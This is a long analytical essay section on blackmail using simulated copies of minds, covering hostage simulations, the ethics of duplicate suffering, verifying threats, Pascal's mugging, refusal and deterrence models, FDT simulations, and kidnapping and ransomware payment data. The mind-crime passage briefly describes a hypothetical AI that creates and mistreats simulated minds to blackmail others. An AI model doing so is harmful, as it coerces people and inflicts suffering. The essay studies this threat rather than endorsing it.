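Rewarding copies for refusing avoids that outcome. If each defensive copy gains *R* by refusing, surrendering is better only when *NT* − *MR* is greater than *L*, so a reward deters surrender as effectively as a punishment of the same size. The reader who proposed the party acknowledged that it wouldn't persuade someone for whom torture was far worse than bliss was good. If a copy's reward were worth only a hundredth of the harm of torture, the bank would need a hundred times as many copies, and each would still feel afraid when reading the thief's message.

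### Using copies to rescue someone from torture

Turchin's *Back to the Future* proposes making copies to help people who are already suffering. If a hostile AI is torturing someone, a benevolent AI creates a thousand versions of her next moment, in which she remembers the pain but no longer feels it. Turchin argues that she should then expect to find herself in one of those versions with a probability of about 99.9%. The benevolent AI repeats this at each later moment of torture. Even if it created only one new version each time, her chance of still being with the torturer would fall to 1 in 1,024 after ten steps.

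Turchin also suggests making the copies from the moment before the pain begins. If the engineer's friends ran a thousand pleasant continuations for every copy the thief tortured, a copy about to refuse would, on Turchin's assumptions, have a 1 in 1,001 chance of torture. This would reduce the expected harm from 50,000 to about 50, and the thief would need about 20,000 copies instead of 20 to make surrender worthwhile. Her friends would then have to run 20 million continuations to keep the same ratio. Turchin expects the benevolent side to win such contests because he assumes that hostile AIs are very rare.

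Elga's principle concerns who someone is now, so Turchin's proposal also has to assume that a person's future is any moment that remembers her present, whatever machine runs it, and that her chance of experiencing each such moment depends on how many copies of it exist. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) disputes this use of counting. Even if cosmologists can estimate how many brains form briefly by chance in empty space, that number alone doesn't determine how strongly anyone should expect to have such a brain's experiences next.

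An early version of Turchin's plan required copies of the painful moment. Reviewers objected that this would add to the suffering, so he changed the plan so that the copies begin after the pain has stopped. He still warns that a mistake could create the suffering the plan is meant to relieve, and that the plan might use up most of the resources in the observable universe. Even if it worked perfectly, it would not stop the torturer's machine or shorten the suffering of the person inside.

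## Whether simulated suffering gives a blackmailer leverage over others

An engineer who is certain that she is the original, at her desk in the bank, has no reason to fear for herself. The thief can still pressure her by threatening to hurt simulated hostages, who don't have to be copies of her. He might have a snapshot of her sister, or of a stranger who once published his own brain scan. In that case he doesn't need her backup or a replica of her office, and he can send the same threat to a human, such as her husband.

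How much pressure this creates depends on what the target believes. Say each simulation would suffer a harm *T*, and she minds it as much as if it were her own. Her credence that a simulation can suffer at all is *s*, and her credence that the thief will torture *N* of them if she refuses, but not if she pays, is *e*. Her expected loss from refusing is then

*s* × *e* × *N* × *T*.

If she would lose 1,000,000 by giving in and *T* is 50,000, as before, giving in is the smaller loss whenever *s* × *e* × *N* is more than 20. Either kind of doubt weakens the threat, but the thief can make up for it by adding hostages. The comparison covers a single threat and leaves out any effect on future attackers.

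### Mind crime as blackmail

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for an AI's mistreatment of minds inside its own computations. His main example is an AI that simulates people in enough detail to make them conscious, studies how they react, and then destroys them. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, adds that an AI might also create such minds for blackmail or to make outsiders unsure whether they are simulations themselves.

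Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, also think that an AI might blackmail others by mistreating minds or threatening to. They add that civilisations might create suffering to extort anyone who wants to reduce it.

Several proposals by Bostrom and Shulman would make hostage simulations harder to keep, though neither author discusses such simulations specifically. They worry that someone could create, imprison and mistreat digital minds inside a private computer without anybody noticing. They suggest something like child protection services for digital minds, with powers to monitor privately owned hardware and perhaps even the private thoughts of AIs. A thief would then have to hide his machines from inspectors, but Bostrom and Shulman concede that cryptography might make this easier.

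Without such controls, the number of hostages could also become very large. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that a population of digital minds could grow exponentially until something held it back.

### Whether a simulation can suffer

Bostrom and Shulman hold that consciousness depends on performing the right computation, not on the material that performs it, so a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious. *Sims and Vulnerability* quotes an argument for taking this possibility seriously: brain cells obey the laws of physics, so mathematics can describe them, and a computer can solve the equations to any desired precision. This shows that a computer could reproduce what a brain does, but it leaves open whether the computer would feel anything. The philosopher John Searle, the best-known critic of the idea, objected that a simulated rainstorm doesn't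 make anybody wet.

Both sides have imagined surgeons replacing a man's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. David Chalmers argues that the man's experience probably wouldn't fade as they did so. If it did, he would keep insisting that he saw bright red when he saw only a faint pink, and Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong. Searle thinks the man might notice that he was going blind, try to say so, and hear his own voice report a red object. *Which Computations Do I Care About* uses the same thought experiment to argue that minds could be made of silicon, though it sharply disagrees with Chalmers about what consciousness is.

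An emulated engineer can't easily doubt that emulations suffer, but her human husband can. If he thinks there is only a 20% chance that they do, a hundred hostages count for as much as twenty who certainly suffer. On the figures above, giving in and refusing are then equally bad. Moderate scepticism doesn't protect him, because the thief can make up for it by running five times as many copies.

The hostages might not have to resemble people. Sotala and Gloor point out that nobody knows how simple a program could be and still suffer. If very simple programs can suffer, a thief could run far more of them on the same computing power. Bostrom and Shulman think that any significant degree of consciousness needs a good deal of computation, which would limit how many hostages a thief could run.

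### Whether running the same torture twice doubles the harm

The formula assumes that a hundred simulations suffer a hundred times as much as one. If they all start from one snapshot and receive identical inputs, they have exactly the same experience, and it isn't obvious that the second run adds any suffering.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, defends Duplication, the view that two brains in the same state have two experiences, against Unification, the view that they share one. Under Unification, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, and torturing someone would cause none if a brain in exactly the same state already existed elsewhere. He also argues that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever anyone does. If Unification were also true, nobody could cause any pain, and the thief's threat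 would be empty.

Arnold Zuboff, the only opponent Bostrom found in print, imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same inputs. Surgeons swap matching parts until all the matter has changed ends. If you had one of these brains, no single swap would move you, yet you would finish at the other end, so Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, regardless of which brain we say has moved.

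Even if Unification were true, it would hardly help the engineer, because it applies only to experiences that match in every detail, and the thief can give each hostage a slightly different room. If he makes the rooms identical, and she thinks Unification and Duplication are each 50% likely, a hundred identical tortures still have an expected harm of 2,525,000, about half what it would be if she were certain of Duplication.

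A puzzle that someone posted online raises the further question of what counts as running a mind at all. The victim, John Smith, appears in five cases:

1. Somebody kidnaps him, scans his brain, tortures him, and restores his body and mind so that no trace remains.
2. A computer simulates the scanned brain through ten seconds of torture, again and again.
3. The computer saves every step of that simulation, then loads the saved steps into memory one after another.
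4. It does the same with encrypted steps, and nobody has the key.
5. It does the same, but with a one-time pad, an encryption method that makes the data look completely random.

The first case is clearly wrong. The last amounts to writing random digits into memory, which can't hurt anyone. Yet each case seems to differ from the one before only in technical detail.

The most natural place to draw a line is between the second case and the third. In the second, the computer calculates each brain state from the previous one, while in the third it only fetches states from a disk, so changing one would not affect the next. Bostrom thinks something like this dependence matters when counting minds. On that view, John Smith suffered when the computer first calculated the states, and replaying them adds no suffering. But a reader of the puzzle pointed to an argument that this line has a strange consequence.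 It would mean that two computers could pass through the same states and differ in what they experience only because one contains extra parts that never do anything.

If replaying a recording creates no new experience, a thief who threatens to replay one recorded torture a million times is threatening no additional suffering. He also has little reason to make the recording, which would take up 120 petabytes for every second by the puzzle's estimate. But Bostrom and Shulman count each rerun of a simulation from a snapshot as additional experience, even on the same computer. They also think that a faster computer produces the same experience in less time. At a hundred times human speed, a hostage would live through a hundred days while the engineer took one day to decide.

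It can be hard to say how many simulated minds a blackmailer holds hostage. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire and component of a computer down the middle with a sheet of insulation. He counts one mind before the split and two afterwards, because the halves could then respond differently to different inputs. If the halves remain linked at every step, he still counts only one. He also argues that the number needn't be whole. A computer with very unreliable parts might complete the right calculation by luck, and he suggests that such a run could contain, say, 0.85 of a mind, whose pain feels no different but counts for less. Ordinary computers are so reliable that this would hardly change the number of hostages.

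### What could prove that the hostages exist

A video of someone screaming is weak evidence that anyone is suffering. Bostrom and Shulman note that a contented digital actor could play a character in pain, just as human actors do. A thief could film such a performance, or generate the video without running any mind.

A cryptographic proof would be stronger evidence. The methods that would let Christiano's controller check an untrusted computer's work could also let the engineer check that a particular snapshot had gone through a particular scene. But if the thief claimed to have made fifty identical runs, he could produce all fifty proofs from a single run. The proof would also cover only what had already happened, and the engineer needs to know what the thief will do if she refuses and whether he will stop if she pays.

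The thief might instead let in an inspector. Bostrom and Shulman suggest checking private computers for crimes with a digital mind that has full access, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then loses its memory of everything else. Its code could be public, so that everyone could verify how it worked. Such an inspector could confirm that the thief had hostages without revealing where they were. However, he would be running it on his own hardware, so he could show it a fake data centre or rewind it until it gave the report he wanted.

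Lying is much cheaper than any of this. In an earlier example, tormenting fifty copies cost $10,000 in computing, while claiming to do so takes only as long as writing a message. If the engineer is sure that simulations suffer, she should give in to a threat against fifty of them only if she is more than 40% confident that it is real. Once bluffers send more than 60% of such messages, she should stop giving in, and even a thief who really has hostages gets nothing.

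That thief then has a reason to offer proof, and the most convincing proof involves torturing somebody first, whereas a bluff hurts nobody. So a target who pays only when she has proof protects herself from liars but rewards the attackers who do the most harm.

She could refuse to look at any proof, like the driver who puts on a blindfold. A reader of Armstrong's story objected that the attacker may already have committed to carrying out the threat if she doesn't look, though she would need some reason to believe that too.

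### Pascal's mugging

A bluffer can also offset the engineer's doubts by claiming more hostages, since typing a bigger number takes no extra effort. Even if she gives his story a one-in-a-billion chance, he only has to claim more than twenty billion hostages.

In 2007 Yudkowsky described the extreme case and called it Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness makes it worth betting on God. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill a number of people too large to write in ordinary digits. Hardly anybody would pay, but someone who multiplies the number of victims by the probability can justify refusing only if the probability is almost unimaginably small, and it is hard to see what could warrant so much confidence.

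Copyable minds make the stranger's story less absurd, because he no longer needs magic to have a vast number of victims. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If an attacker claimed to control such a star, the engineer should pay if she thought the probability that his threat was real exceeded two in a trillion trillion.

She might answer that the more hostages the thief claims to have, the less she should believe the threat. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to a threat against ten hostages, 1% to a hundred and 0.1% to a thousand. The expected harm is then 50,000 each time, far below the 1,000,000 she would lose by giving in, and the thief gains nothing by exaggerating. The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason for lowering credence this way. If one person decides the fate of a billion victims, almost everyone in that scenario is a victim, so she should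 be very surprised to be the one deciding.

This answer works well against threats that involve fantastic numbers of copies, but less well when the number is ordinary. A thief who is known to run fifty copies may well have the hardware for a hundred, so his target has no good reason to halve her credence in the threat when he says a hundred instead of fifty.

Another answer is to cap the total harm she takes into account. With a cap below 1,000,000, no number of hostages could make her pay. But she would also see no difference between twenty tortured minds and twenty billion when she could rescue them without paying.

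At such tiny probabilities, she should also consider equally remote ways paying might cause a disaster. The stranger might use his powers on even more people because the threat worked. If she has no reason to think paying is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, the huge possible harms on each side cancel out. This reply is weaker against a thief whose threat she has some evidence for.

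### Whether caring makes an agent easier to extort

A reader of Armstrong's story pointed out that caring about others appears to be a disadvantage, because an attacker can extort an AI that cares about people by threatening to torture simulated ones. The same threat would not work on a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible.

Others objected that an attacker could threaten a paperclip maximiser's paperclips. The reader replied that making paperclips and then melting them would leave the maximiser no worse off, so the attacker would have to invade its territory and destroy the ones it already had. An attacker can, however, simulate torture on its own computers. Someone else replied that this depends on what the maximiser wants. If it values every second that a paperclip exists, it might welcome paperclips made only to be melted later.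 If it hates bent paperclips, the attacker can bend some.

A second objection was that an attacker can always threaten *not* to make paperclips. An offer to make 100 paperclips can equally be described as a threat to make 900 fewer than the attacker could. The reader measured losses from the same kind of default that people use to tell blackmail from trade, and argued that an attacker can push a caring AI far below that default but can't do the same to the maximiser. He compared this to one side holding 100 hostages and the other holding one. His critic doubted that comparing numbers would settle anything, because each side compares only the options open to it and their losses aren't on a common scale.

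The asymmetry seems real, but the maximiser's narrow goal isn't what protects it. In another discussion, someone imagined a creature that can't bear the existence of any heap containing a non-prime number of pebbles. That goal is as narrow as making paperclips, yet anyone on a distant planet could extort the creature by building such heaps and sending it pictures. An agent is exposed to blackmail if other people can easily make, in any quantity, something it wants not to exist. Suffering fits that description once minds run on computers. People who hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh torture, one of the views that Sotala and Gloor survey, would be especially exposed.

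### Not caring as a defence

In a short story posted online, aliens torture a trillion simulations of people whose brain scans leaked over an unencrypted wireless link. They promise to stop if humanity marches its ten billion citizens into death camps. General Thud's assistant, Fred, calculates that surrendering would cause less harm overall. Thud fires him and goes back to sleep. Fred then has nightmares about the simulations, and his analyst offers to teach him a procedure to stop caring about them.

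Fred would certainly sleep better if he didn't care about simulations. If attackers knew that nobody cared about simulations, they would have no reason to torture any as hostages, so in that respect the simulations might be better off too. A thief with a recent snapshot could use a copy to check whether the engineer was really indifferent, just as he could check a surrogate goal.

But an attacker who can't run that test may try anyway. One reader of the story noted that the aliens would allow for a small chance that Fred still cared, and that trying would take almost no effort. Attackers could also change hostages, by physically kidnapping nine-tenths of humanity or threatening to destroy China, and Fred would have to stop caring about those people as well. Another reader observed that a rock is immune to such threats because it cares about nothing.

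Indifference would also permit much cruelty unrelated to blackmail. If the engineer didn't care about copies, she wouldn't object to a hosting company that made thousands of them work in constant pain, and she would have no reason to report it or support inspections. Her copies would inherit her attitude, so the ones in the thief's machine wouldn't care about each other either. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They want such principles mainly to prevent digital minds from becoming an abused lower caste, which general indifference would allow.

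They do accept that the law might treat some copies differently for practical reasons. For example, it might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the motive for producing them. Refusing to pay for hostages similarly removes the motive for taking them, and it doesn't require believing that the hostages' pain is unimportant.

Readers of the story made a similar point when they asked why Fred's concern for the simulations should be blamed rather than the reasoning that led him to surrender. The engineer can give the hostages' suffering its full weight in everything else she does, including calling the police, helping them find the thief's machines and paying for inspectors, and still not send the password. The hostages then depend on a rescue, or on the thief deciding that torturing them would gain him nothing.

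## Whether a policy of refusing deters attackers

The engineer's refusal protects the hostages only if it makes the thief decide that threatening her isn't worth the trouble. Let *q* be the chance that she complies, *G* his gain if she does, *k* the cost of making the threat, and *C* the cost of carrying it out if she refuses. The threat pays when

*q* × *G* > *k* + (1 − *q*) × *C*,

which is the same as *q* > (*k* + *C*)/(*G* + *C*).

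| Kind of threat | *G* | *k* | *C* | Compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 100 | 20 | 10 | 27% |
| Cheap simulation | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1% |
| Cheap simulation, smaller demand | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
| Bluff, with no copies | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1% |

To deter a threat that takes a lot of computing to carry out, she has to convince the thief that she would refuse about three times in four, or about 99 times in 100 if the simulation takes little computing. Hardly any reputation for refusing will stop a thief who is bluffing, but his threats hurt nobody if she ignores them.

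Other people can raise the threshold for her. If sending the message put the thief at a risk of arrest that he would pay 20 to avoid, he would need a compliance rate of about 21% even with cheap simulation.

### Testing the policy on a copy

A thief with a recent snapshot can test the threat on a copy instead of guessing *q*, and this changes whom a refusal protects.

Suppose one bank engineer in ten would give in to an expensive threat. A thief who can't tell them apart loses an average of 19 by threatening one at random, because on average he collects 10, spends 20 on the threat and spends 9 on carrying it out. He therefore leaves all ten alone. If he can test their copies, he threatens only the one who would give in and makes 80 before the cost of testing, or 8 for each engineer tested, so he profits if a test costs less than 8. Testing puts only that engineer at risk, because she had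 been protected by the thief's inability to tell her from the nine who would refuse.

A refusal mainly helps other people if there are no tests, because it lowers the average compliance that attackers expect. Tests give each engineer a selfish reason to refuse.

But a thief won't test an engineer first if a failed threat costs him less than the test. When simulation is cheap, each refuser costs him only 1.1. If it costs 2 to test an engineer by building a replica of her office and running her copy in it, he makes about 9 per engineer by threatening all ten untested and about 8 by testing first. So he threatens the nine refusers too, and tortures copies of them. Cheap computing therefore makes refusal easier to verify but also gives attackers less reason to check.

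Testing can also reveal the rare situation in which a policy fails. Suppose the engineer would give in to one version of the threat in a thousand, perhaps one that mentions her dead brother. A thief who picked a version at random would succeed only 0.1% of the time, too rarely to profit even if simulation were inexpensive. If he can test versions on copies at a cost of 0.01 each, he finds one that works after spending about 10, sends it to her and collects 100. The search is unprofitable only if she would give in to fewer than about one version in 10,000.

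An attacker who tests threats on a copy can use only the weaknesses he can reproduce in the original. If the copy gives in only after thirty hours without sleep, he learns nothing useful unless he can keep the original awake that long. A simple habit, such as deleting every message that contains a threat, also leaves him fewer weaknesses to look for than judging each threat carefully would.

### Building a reputation by refusing

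Even if nobody can test her, the engineer can refuse early threats in the hope of discouraging later ones. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a puzzle about this strategy. A chain has shops in twenty towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 and the rival earns 1. If the rival opens a shop, the chain can either share the market, in which case each earns 2, or start a price war, in which case each earns 0.

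In the twentieth town the chain should share, because there is nobody left to scare off. Fighting the rival in the nineteenth town therefore won't change what happens in the twentieth, so the chain should share with him too, and he can work this out. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town, even though it seems sensible to fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest. Selten accepted the logic but said that in the chain's place he would try deterrence anyway.

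In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed that a little doubt about the chain's motives can make deterrence rational. In the engineer's case, suppose the thieves think there is a small chance that she prefers refusing to giving in. If she gives in once, they know she doesn't, and every later thief will threaten her. Even an engineer who would rather give in would therefore refuse at first to preserve their doubt, and the thieves stay away because they expect this.

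How long thieves stay away depends on how many threats are still to come. Let *b* be the probability of refusal at which a thief breaks even. With *n* threats to come, thieves stay away if the chance that the target truly prefers refusing is above *bⁿ*. If that chance is one in a thousand and *b* is one half, ten remaining threats are enough. When simulation takes little compute, *b* is about 98.9%, and it takes 631 remaining threats. Reputation is then a weaker deterrent because each thief risks so little by finding out whether the target is bluffing.

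The model also assumes that she loses less by refusing once than she gains by avoiding one threat. This isn't true of the engineer. If the thief carries out his threat, refusing leaves her 90 worse off than giving in would. She gains 10 from each later threat she avoids, so refusing has to prevent more than nine of them to leave her better off overall.

A thief with a snapshot of an engineer's mind could find out whether her policy of refusing is a bluff. He could tell a copy that this is the last threat it will ever face, and see whether it still refuses. The copy would refuse if she does so on principle, but would give in if she refuses only to deter future thieves. Restarting from the snapshot also lets him hide his failures. If he threatens a thousand copies in private and all of them refuse, other thieves learn nothing about her.

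*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* treats prediction as a kind of instant reputation, because if others can partly see how someone decides, what she is about to do already affects how they treat her. The paper tests whether dispositions that take this into account spread through a population of simulated agents.

One simulation starts with 10,000 agents, divided equally into three kinds, who meet in random pairs. One kind always cooperates, another always defects, as CDT recommends, and the third follows FDT. Both agents in a pair get 7 points if they cooperate and 4 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal that identifies the other's kind correctly 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent and defect otherwise. In the first generation, they average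 6.8 points, against 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators. In each generation, 1% of the agents die and 1% reproduce, in a lottery that favours high scorers, and the FDT agents eventually dominate.

When the signal is right only 60% of the time, they defect like everyone else and so have no advantage. They begin to win at around 65%.

Another simulation is closer to blackmail because a prediction determines which situation the agent faces. It uses a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. One box always holds 1,000. The other holds 10,000 only if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expects the agent to leave the 1,000 behind when it sees that both boxes are full. FDT agents leave it in that case and average 9,910, while CDT agents take both boxes and average 1,100. FDT takes over so quickly that starting the population with only CDT agents makes little difference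 after 200 generations.

None of these games includes a blackmailer, so they show only that a predictable disposition can benefit its holder when others respond to it. The predictor also never changes its strategy, whereas real attackers would. If nearly every target refused, attackers who relied on threats would fail and drop out. Being willing to give in would then do targets no harm, so it could slowly become common again, until threats began to work. A population might therefore swing between refusing and giving in, but the simulations don't test this.

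### What happens when governments refuse ransoms

Terrorists took American diplomats hostage in Khartoum in March 1973. President Nixon said publicly that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the terrorists killed two Americans and a Belgian. The United States has officially refused concessions to terrorists ever since. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a RAND Corporation paper, Jenkins (2018) looks for signs that the policy has worked.

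Jenkins starts from a database of 356 Americans whom terrorists and other groups kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. It lists 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s, 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. These figures show no clear effect of the policy, but there might have been more kidnappings without it, which is hard to tell with an average of only eight a year.

Comparing countries doesn't settle whether refusing deters kidnappers either. Brazil released 15 prisoners in 1969 to free the American ambassador, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss, which suggests that giving in encouraged larger demands. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, which refused to negotiate. They had declined in both countries by the mid-1970s, and RAND's researchers thought this was mainly because the governments had crushed the groups responsible.

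Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, found stronger evidence for refusing. They modelled kidnappings as random events whose average rate can jump at certain dates, and applied the model to three groups of countries that differ in how often terrorists win concessions. Terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and between 26% and 57% more from 1978 to 2013.

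The groups differed less in practice than in their official policies. According to Jenkins, between 2001 and 2013 kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases with American hostages and 10.4% of those with British ones. The figure was 23.8% for ten countries whose governments reportedly pay ransoms. If kidnappers treated these figures as *q*, the difference would matter only to those who needed a chance of concessions between about 10% and 24% to break even. Someone who needed 27% would threaten neither group, and someone who needed 1.1% would threaten both.

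New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) reaches the opposite conclusion about deterrence, finding no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens became hostages. The think tank used public sources to build a database of 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. Americans were the largest group, with 225, followed by 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British.

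The findings conflict partly because Brandt and colleagues examine whether more kidnappings follow when terrorists win concessions, while New America compares countries' totals. A total also depends on how many of a country's citizens are within the kidnappers' reach. If three times as many Americans as French people worked in dangerous places, the figures above would mean that each American faced about half the risk. New America doesn't adjust for this, so its totals can't rule out a deterrent effect.

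The results of Brandt and colleagues could also have another explanation. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda's kidnappers in the former French colonies of North Africa found Europeans easier to reach than Americans or Britons. Kidnappings of Europeans might have risen there whether or not their governments paid. Brandt and colleagues also assume that kidnappers choose victims by nationality, but a 2015 West Point study reviewed by Jenkins found that they often take whoever is available.

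There is less dispute that hostages fare worse when their governments refuse to pay ransoms. According to New America, 81% of hostages from European Union countries other than Britain went free after capture by jihadist groups, compared with 33% of British and 25% of American hostages. Refusing ransoms can't explain the whole gap, since the jihadists were also especially hostile to Britain and the United States.

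Even so, the figures suggest that refusing can lose more hostages than it saves. Among British hostages, 67% didn't go free, about three and a half times the 19% for the rest of the EU. If policy explained the whole difference, refusing would have to make kidnapping three and a half times rarer to reduce the number of people who never went free. The largest estimate from Brandt and colleagues implies that it makes kidnapping less than twice as rare. This comparison leaves out the harm terrorists do with ransom money, one of the main reasons governments give for refusing.

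### What ransomware victims pay

Ransomware gangs resemble the thief with a stolen backup more than kidnappers do. They break into computers remotely, lock or steal the owner's data, and demand money to unlock it or keep it private. Like the thief, they can threaten many people with little effort.

Fewer victims of cyber extortion now pay. Coveware, which advises companies during these attacks, found that 23% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. When attackers had stolen data but not locked it, 19% paid. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the overall share of its clients who paid reached a new low in the second quarter of 2026, and that the share for data theft alone fell to 15%.

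Other payment rates are higher because they cover different victims. The security company Sophos (2026) found that 48% of victims paid when attackers had encrypted their data, close to the average of the previous few years. These victims may need the data to keep operating, and the figure leaves out companies that stopped the attack in time. The decline is therefore clearer among Coveware's clients than among victims with encrypted data.

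So far, ransomware attacks haven't become less common as a smaller share of victims pay. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* summarises figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. In 2025, the share of victims who paid fell to 28%, the lowest on record, but gangs claimed 50% more attacks than the year before. Chainalysis had traced about $820 million in payments for 2025, compared with $813 million in its first count for 2024. Both totals grow as it identifies more payments.

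So the gangs carried out 50% more attacks but took in about as much as before, which means each attack earned them roughly a third less. Attackers close to breaking even should have cut back. They didn't, which suggests that attacks cost little enough to be worthwhile even when few victims pay. If 15% of victims paid $150,000 each, for example, an attack would bring in $22,500 on average, and any gang that spent less than that per victim would still profit.

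Gangs can also change what they ask for. The median payment rose 368% in 2025, to nearly $60,000, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes other groups, such as Akira, that attack large numbers of medium-sized companies. These attacks are cheap and the demands usually lower, and a larger share of victims pay. In the break-even calculation, these gangs accept a smaller *G* for a higher *q*.

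Britain plans to go further by banning some victims from paying. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), a press release of 3 December, says that the ban will cover schools, councils and hospitals. Martin's *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (2026) reports that it will also cover operators of critical infrastructure. The government intends to enact the ban in a forthcoming National Security Bill. It has dropped an earlier plan to require victims to get a licence before paying, so medium-sized and large organisations outside the ban will only have to report a payment afterwards.

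The ban is a precommitment that attackers can read about, and it covers some of the victims most likely to pay. In the Sophos survey, which covers several countries, 72% of affected local and state government organisations paid, more than in any other sector. But nobody can yet measure the ban's effect. Jenkins reports that Italy and Colombia each had a similar ban on paying kidnappers for a time, with little apparent effect, and warns that such laws may simply lead people to negotiate in secret.

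### Which findings could apply to copies

Attackers' ignorance of the policy should matter less for copyable minds. Kidnappers may seize a foreigner without knowing her nationality, let alone her government's policy, and by the time they find out, they have already gone to the trouble of capturing her. The thief can read the engineer's name on the snapshot and test her policy before he makes any demand. The kidnapping data, which show weak deterrence, may therefore underestimate how well refusal could deter an attacker who tests the policy first.

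Copying does not stop attackers from looking for someone else who will give in, however. When Argentina's government took a hard line on kidnapping in the 1970s, guerrillas began to demand ransoms from companies instead, and the sums rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Similarly, if the engineer always refuses, the thief can send the same threat to her husband or the bank's directors, so her policy protects her copies only if the people who care about them share it.

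The ransomware figures also suggest that people are less willing to pay for a promise they can't check. Victims can test a key that unlocks their data, but they can't confirm that a gang has deleted what it stole. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they found data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 attackers stole customer records from a company called Klue. After someone reportedly paid for their deletion, a separate criminal group turned out to still have samples. Coveware thinks victims' growing awareness of such outcomes helps explain why fewer pay.

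A thief who promises to stop torturing copies is in the same position as these gangs. He can keep the snapshot after the engineer pays and start again next month. Paying may therefore not save the copies, which gives her a reason to refuse even if refusing deters nobody.

Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups reduces kidnapping more than any policy on ransoms. Punishment should also deter someone who steals a copy of a mind, because it leaves him worse off whatever the target decides. But he may be much harder to find than a kidnapper, because he doesn't have to seize or guard anyone in person.

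### Attackers whom refusal does not deter

Some attackers gain from doing the harm, which makes *C* negative. If the thief gains 1 from tormenting the copies and loses 0.1 by making the threat, he gains overall even if he is certain that the engineer will refuse. Attackers who take no pleasure in the harm can also gain from it. Jenkins notes that terrorists sometimes make demands they know a government will reject, so that they can kill the hostages and blame the government. The Islamic State also killed some captives to attract recruits and to frighten other countries into paying.

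Attackers who have already committed themselves, as in a commitment race, can't change course when they learn of a target's policy of refusing. But they decide whether to commit based on how they expect targets to respond. If four engineers in ten give in, committing to an expensive threat against all of them is worthwhile, and one more refusal hardly matters. The threat stops being worthwhile if only two in ten give in. Deterring these attackers therefore takes many refusers whose policies are known in advance, which a law might achieve more easily than one person's resolve.

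Other attackers wrongly expect the target to give in. The American policy on hostages has been easy to misread, because the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to get hostages released in Lebanon, and the government has never stopped families from paying ransoms privately. An old backup can also mislead an attacker. Suppose the engineer adopted her refusal policy last week and the thief has a backup from last month. The copy gives in because it predates the policy, so he threatens the original, who refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that if predictors make enough such errors, paying becomes the better policy.

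With the engineer's figures, refusing is better only if it makes threats more than ten times rarer. In a hypothetical group of a hundred thieves who would all threaten her if she were known to give in, three enjoy the torture, four have already committed themselves and eight have backups from before she adopted her policy. These fifteen would threaten her even though she refuses, so she would do better to give in, provided that all the thieves kept their word. If she announced her new policy and its date, and six of the eight realised that their backups were out of date, only nine would still threaten her and refusing would be slightly better. The margin would be wider if the three who enjoy the torture would carry on after she gave in.
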